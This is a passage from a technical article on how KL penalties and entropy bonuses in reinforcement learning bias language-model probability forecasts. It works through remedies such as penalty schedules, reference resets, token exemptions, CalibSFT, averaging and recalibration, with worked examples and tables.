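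These results show that training on long chains of reasoning can be stable without a penalty. That is some evidence about forecasters, which also write long chains of reasoning and train with similar algorithms. The results are much weaker evidence about the size of the bias. Brier scores differ so little between nearby forecasts that a β of 0.01 could shift forecasts considerably even if it had no visible effect in mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics tests also doesn't measure whether events forecast at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time.

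### Can a forecaster exploit its score?

The standard reason for the penalty, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also gives, is that a policy may exploit errors in a learned reward. This reason is weaker when the score depends on real events, because the wording of an answer cannot change the score for a given probability.

Flawed data can still bias training. A question may have the wrong recorded outcome, or the news given to the model may reveal the result. If a language model writes the training questions, they may resolve "no" more often than the questions users ask, and training would then make forecasts too low for users' questions. A KL penalty would reduce this bias, but it would weaken everything the model correctly learned from outcomes just as much. Correcting the data addresses the error without weakening what the model correctly learned.

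The average score on past questions is also only an estimate of the score on future ones. A model can fit chance patterns in 20 outcomes, much as it can fit the errors of a learned reward. This part of the usual argument still applies to forecasting, and it reduces to the Bayesian case, with the same conditions on the reference model, β and averaging.

Training can keep answers readable and valid without biasing the probabilities. Turtel and colleagues used no KL penalty in their 2026 runs and gave invalid outputs a fixed low reward, such as −1 under the Brier score and −8 under the log score. Ye and colleagues add a reward for valid formatting and correct tool calls, and prove that under their assumptions this reward leaves the best forecasts unchanged.

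## Ways to remove or correct the bias

A trainer can avoid the bias by changing the objective, applying the KL penalty and entropy bonus to only some tokens, or starting from a better reference model. Someone who has only the finished model can correct its forecasts. Each remedy leaves some errors in place, because the shift toward the reference model, the random variation between answers and the starting model's own tendencies have different causes.

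### Changing the objective

Setting β and λ to zero removes all of the bias from the optimum, for both written and token-probability forecasts. Errors caused by too little training remain. The trainer also loses the penalty's benefits with small data sets and needs another safeguard against unreadable text.

A compromise is to keep the penalty early in training and reduce it to zero later. The timing matters because the policy needs many steps to reach its new optimum. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of every report by exp(η × (score − penalty)), where η is the step size and the penalty is β times the report's log-ratio to the reference. The next table uses the running example, with a belief of 90 percent and a reference model whose reports average 60 percent. The number of steps times η is 1,000, five times the value at which an unpenalized run reached 84 percent.

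| Schedule for β | Average report at the end |
|---|---|
| 0.005 throughout | 84.0% |
| 0.005, then zero for the last tenth | 85.7% |
| Steady decline from 0.005 to zero | 87.5% |
| 0.005, then zero for the second half | 88.0% |
| Zero throughout | 88.6% |

In written forecasts, switching the penalty off for the last tenth of the run recovers less than two of the six points, and the scatter from an entropy bonus fades just as slowly. Forecasts given as token probabilities recover much faster. If a β of 0.04 has held such a forecast at 87.0 percent, removing the penalty brings it within a tenth of a point of 90 percent after one-fiftieth of the same training length.

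Enlarging the reward is another way to lower the coefficients relative to it. Multiplying every score by ten raises the average report from 84 to 89.3 percent when β is 0.005. This method has no advantage over changing the coefficients directly, and the trainer may have to lower the learning rate to compensate for the larger rewards. If the code divides scores by their standard deviation and applies the penalty separately, the factor of ten cancels and the bias stays the same.

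### Resetting the reference

Resetting the KL penalty's reference to the current policy after each round of training reduces the bias toward the original model's forecasts. If each round is trained to convergence, k rounds act like one round with a KL coefficient of β/k. Resetting doesn't remove the random spread that an entropy bonus adds to forecasts, and the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the original model.

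Huang and colleagues showed in their theory of post-training that resets can also speed up learning by keeping the probability of the best response from collapsing. They call this collapse "coverage collapse" because coverage measures how readily a policy produces the best response.

To see how the collapse begins, suppose the belief is 90 percent and the policy writes 50, 80 and 90 percent with probabilities 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. Basic policy-gradient training changes each report's logit in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. This is 0.05 × 0.0395 = 0.002 for "90" and 0.75 × 0.0295 = 0.022 for "80". The logit of "80" therefore grows 11 times as fast, and the probability of "90" falls even though "90" is the better report.

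In the problem that Huang and colleagues construct, this decline is so extreme that the number of steps needed to come within ε of the best reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. A weak penalty toward a fixed reference does not help, because it noticeably counteracts the decline only after the best response has almost disappeared. With resets and a strong penalty in every round, the number of steps grows only about as fast as 1/ε³.

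Their convergence theorem also applies to the running example. If every round ends close enough to its own optimum, the expected reward after T rounds is at most β ln(2C)/T below the best possible, where C is the average number of attempts the starting model needs to produce the best response. With whole-number percentages, the starting model writes exactly 90 about once in 2,300 answers, so C is about 2,300. After 40 rounds with a β of 0.04, the theorem limits the loss to 0.0084, and the loss calculated earlier is 0.0007.

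In this example, however, the theorem requires a KL divergence of no more than about one billionth from each round's optimum. Huang and colleagues note that training code commonly takes only one to four gradient steps per round.

The guarantees on the number of steps also rest on a simplified model. Its internal features are fixed, with trainable weights on top, and the reward is linear in those features. It treats each response as a single unit instead of a sequence of tokens. The reward is a fixed function of the response, whereas a forecast's score also depends on a chance outcome. The theory therefore gives a reason to try resets, but it can't reliably predict how many rounds a real forecaster would need.

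### Exempting the forecast from the penalty

A trainer who uses the KL penalty only to keep the reasoning readable can exclude the tokens that state the forecast from the penalty. If the model's belief does not depend on its written reasoning, this removes the bias completely, because the model can state its belief after any reasoning without being penalized. Any entropy bonus must also exclude these tokens, or the stated forecast will still vary randomly.

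Exempting the reported number from the KL penalty may still leave some bias, because a model may need its reasoning to arrive at its belief. Suppose one news article raises the chance of an event from 60 to 70 percent, and the starting model mentions the article in 40 percent of its answers. If its reasoning omits the article, the model can do no better than report 60 percent. The omission raises the expected Brier score by 0.01, so with a β of 0.005 the best policy multiplies the odds of mentioning the article by e², or 7.4. The model then mentions it 83 percent of the time and reports 68.3 percent on average, rather than 70, because the penalty on the reasoning preserves some of the starting model's tendency to overlook the article.

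Blocking the training signal from the reasoning, as Singh and colleagues did for football forecasts, fully preserves that tendency. In this example, the model would still mention the article 40 percent of the time, and its average report would be 64 percent. However, the reasoning would no longer need a penalty to protect it. The trainer should then remove the penalty from the number too, because a penalty on the number alone biases it especially strongly when the reasoning cannot change.

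Singh and colleagues also trained the model to forecast directly, without reasoning first. This was the version that matched the betting market's calibration. It was also better calibrated than a frontier model without this training, but the two had the same Brier score, so the frontier model must have been better at telling likely wins from unlikely ones.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) train both parts with a method called DCPO, which rewards the reasoning for a correct answer and the stated confidence for its calibration. They prove that when a model is overconfident but still more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, the update that raises accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration. On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO. A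 forecaster of yes-or-no events has no separate reward for correct answers, so it avoids this conflict. But the masks that DCPO uses to reward the two kinds of tokens separately could also give each kind its own β.

### Reading the forecast from a separate output

Training can also adjust a model's confidence without having it write a number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CREDO, a method that adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has answered and discussed its uncertainty, CREDO takes the probability of the "high" token relative to the "low" one as the confidence and trains it directly on the squared error. The method has no KL penalty.

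Reading the confidence this way removes the random variation that comes from sampling a number, though different reasoning can still lead to different confidences. It also lets the program calculate exactly how a small change in the confidence would affect the error, whereas with sampled numbers it gets only a score for each attempt. A trainer who kept a KL penalty on the text could exempt this output from it. However, the user needs access to the model's token probabilities.

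Fan and colleagues compared the parts of the method in single runs on mathematics:

| How the confidence is produced and trained | ECE |
|---|---|
| Special tokens, trained directly (CREDO) | 0.094 |
| Special tokens, trained only through rewards | 0.262 |
| Average over the digits the model might write, trained directly | 0.251 |
| Separate small predictor added to an ordinary GRPO model | 0.106 |

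The separate predictor came close to the full method without influencing the model's training. Most of the calibration therefore seems to come from training a dedicated output directly. In the same runs, DCPO had an ECE of 0.222, well above the 0.128 that Ma and colleagues reported, so such figures depend heavily on the set-up.

CREDO introduces its own bias. To reduce noise, it uses a training target that is half the correctness of the individual answer and half the average correctness of all eight answers to the question. Fan and colleagues prove that the best confidence then lies between the answer's own chance of being correct and the question's average. For an answer with a 90 percent chance on a question with an average of 60 percent, the best confidence is 77 percent. For forecasts of a future event, averaging would neither cause this shrinkage nor reduce the noise, because every forecast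 of the event shares one outcome and the average equals that outcome.

### Changing the starting model

The remedies so far leave the starting model as it is. Wang and colleagues instead retrain it before reinforcement learning, so that it uses the whole confidence range. Their method, CalibSFT, has four steps:

1. The model answers each of 36,915 mathematics questions 50 times.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence, the average of the question's success rate and the answer's own result (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 answers are correct, the correct ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3.
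3. The program draws 349 examples for each of 100 target values. Without this balancing, 61 percent of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns to state the target confidence after every answer, but it learns the reasoning only from correct ones.

The targets for a question average to its success rate, so they preserve the truthful confidence for that question. Balancing is meant to give reinforcement learning many different values to choose from, but it breaks this property. In a comparison on mathematics, balancing lowered the ECE from 0.164 to 0.142 but slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.166 to 0.173.

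Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with five methods, starting from either the original or the retrained model. Besides RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, they used ReDoubt, which trains confidence on a version of the log score, and C3RL, which uses whole numbers from 0 to 9. The 16 benchmarks are split evenly between mathematics and other kinds of reasoning.

| Method | Mathematics ECE, original start | Mathematics ECE, CalibSFT start | Other ECE, original start | Other ECE, CalibSFT start |
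|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.480 | 0.174 |

The ECE fell in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and benchmark, and average accuracy rose by one to two percentage points. On mathematics, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning reached an ECE of 0.142, about the same as RLCR alone. Combining the two lowered the ECE to 0.086, so each corrects errors that the other leaves.

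Generating the 50 answers per question takes the most compute, about 147 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for an RLCR run. Ten answers per question would take about 32 GPU-hours.

These runs had no KL penalty, so they show only that a better starting model helps even without one. If the trainer used a penalty, the retrained model could also serve as the reference. The penalty would then pull forecasts less strongly if the retrained model's reports varied more, and in a better direction if they were closer to the truth.

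A forecaster cannot copy the second step directly. Fifty forecasts of one event share a single outcome, so the success rate would always be 0 or 1. The trainer would need a substitute, such as the frequency of similar past events, which Singh and colleagues used as a reward.

### Averaging several answers

A user who cannot retrain the model can average several of its answers. In the running example with a β of 0.005, a single answer adds 0.0056 to the expected Brier score. Averaging seven answers reduces this to 0.0039, but averaging more cannot reduce it below 0.0036, because the model's mean answer is six percentage points too low.

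Fan and colleagues found the same limit when they replaced the sampled confidence of several trained models with the average over the digits each model might have written. For RLCR on mathematics, the AUROC rose from 83.1 to 85.2 percent, but the ECE stayed almost the same, at 0.163 compared with 0.159.

Averaging separately trained models also fails to remove the bias they share if they were trained with the same KL penalty and reference model. The best forecaster in Turtel and colleagues (2025) combined seven runs and had a Brier score of 0.190. Any pull common to all seven would remain in the combined forecast.

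The median of several answers can be less biased than their average under GRPO's version of the KL penalty. In the running example, that version produces a long tail of low answers, which lowers the average to 88 percent, but the median of five answers is exactly 90 percent in at least 96 percent of cases. Under the textbook penalty, the median is about as biased as the average because the penalty shifts the whole distribution.

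### Inverting the formula

If the reference weight w and the reference model's average report m are known, the user can solve the formula for the belief:

p = (q − wm) / (1 − w)

If the average report q is 0.82, w is 0.2 and m is 0.5, the corrected forecast is (0.82 − 0.10)/0.8 = 0.90. The correction also multiplies any remaining scatter by 1/(1 − w), or 1.25 here, so it works best on an average of many reports.

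This correction is difficult because m, the reference average, usually varies by question. An average report of 82 percent could also come from a belief of 80 percent and an m of 90 percent. Using an m of 50 percent for that question would give a corrected forecast of 90 percent, increasing the error from two points to ten. In general, the corrected forecast is off by w/(1 − w) times the error in m, or a quarter of that error when w is 0.2.

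A trainer who still has the reference model can avoid this by sampling its forecasts on the same question. The sample also gives their spread, which determines w for a given β. With a β of 0.005, a spread of 5 points instead of 10 raises w from 0.2 to 0.5, so a belief of 90 percent with a reference average of 50 becomes a report of 70. Correcting that report with a w of 0.2 would recover only 75 percent.

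Token probabilities are easier to correct, because the belief can be calculated from the earlier condition for the best report, using the report, the coefficients and the reference model's probability of "Yes". For example, under the Brier score with a β of 0.04 and no entropy bonus, a report of 87 percent and a reference probability of 60 percent give a belief of 90 percent. The program can read the reference probability directly, so it needs no repeated sampling.

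Both inversions assume that training finished, that the reference stayed fixed and that the code applied the textbook penalty. If either gives an impossible result, then one of these assumptions, or the value used for w or m, is wrong. For example, with a w of 0.2 and an m of 0.5, a report of 95 percent would imply a belief of 106 percent.

### Recalibrating on outcomes

To recalibrate, the user fits a curve from forecasts to observed frequencies, using resolved events that were not part of training, and applies the curve to new forecasts. This corrects average errors from any cause, including too little training, and does not require the reference model or the KL and entropy coefficients.

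A correction curve that depends only on the forecast cannot distinguish between questions that have the same forecast but different beliefs. For example, two equally common kinds of question might both have a w of 0.2. If the model's belief is 90 percent and the reference model's average forecast is 50 percent on the first kind, and these are 80 and 90 percent on the second, the model will forecast 82 percent on both.

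| Correction | Forecast when the belief is 90% | Forecast when the belief is 80% | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 0.0034 |
| Inversion with m = 50% for both | 90% | 90% | 0.0050 |
| Recalibration on outcomes | 85% | 85% | 0.0025 |
| Inversion with each question's own m | 90% | 80% | 0 |

Recalibration makes these forecasts perfectly calibrated, since 85 percent of the events happen. Each forecast is still five points from the belief.

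How well a correction works also depends on the shape of the curve it can fit. Temperature scaling multiplies every forecast's log-odds by one factor, and Platt scaling also adds a constant. If forecasts are pulled toward 50 percent with a w of 0.2, restoring a belief of 90 percent takes a factor of 1.45, but restoring a belief of 60 percent takes only 1.26, so no single factor corrects every forecast exactly. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve but needs more data.

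Dai and colleagues trained a language model with one billion parameters to read a question and its original forecast and produce a corrected probability, so questions with the same forecast can receive different corrections. They trained it on 7,824 resolved questions and tested it on questions that resolved later. Its forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those from the traditional methods. It also improved the forecasts of models that other teams had trained to forecast, and the gains carried over to questions from Kalshi, a platform absent from its training data.

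This calibrator's training also adds a term to the log score, a KL divergence that pulls its estimates toward human forecasts, so its optimum can differ from the outcome frequency. On these questions the human crowd was much better calibrated than the untrained language models, so it is a better target than a typical reference model.

The number of resolved questions limits how well any recalibration works. Suppose the forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points and a Brier score of 0.165. A straight-line correction needs a slope of 1.25 to undo a w of 0.2. With 100 resolved questions, the standard error of the estimated slope is about 0.16, too large to reliably distinguish 1.25 from a slope of 1, which would mean no correction. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.05.
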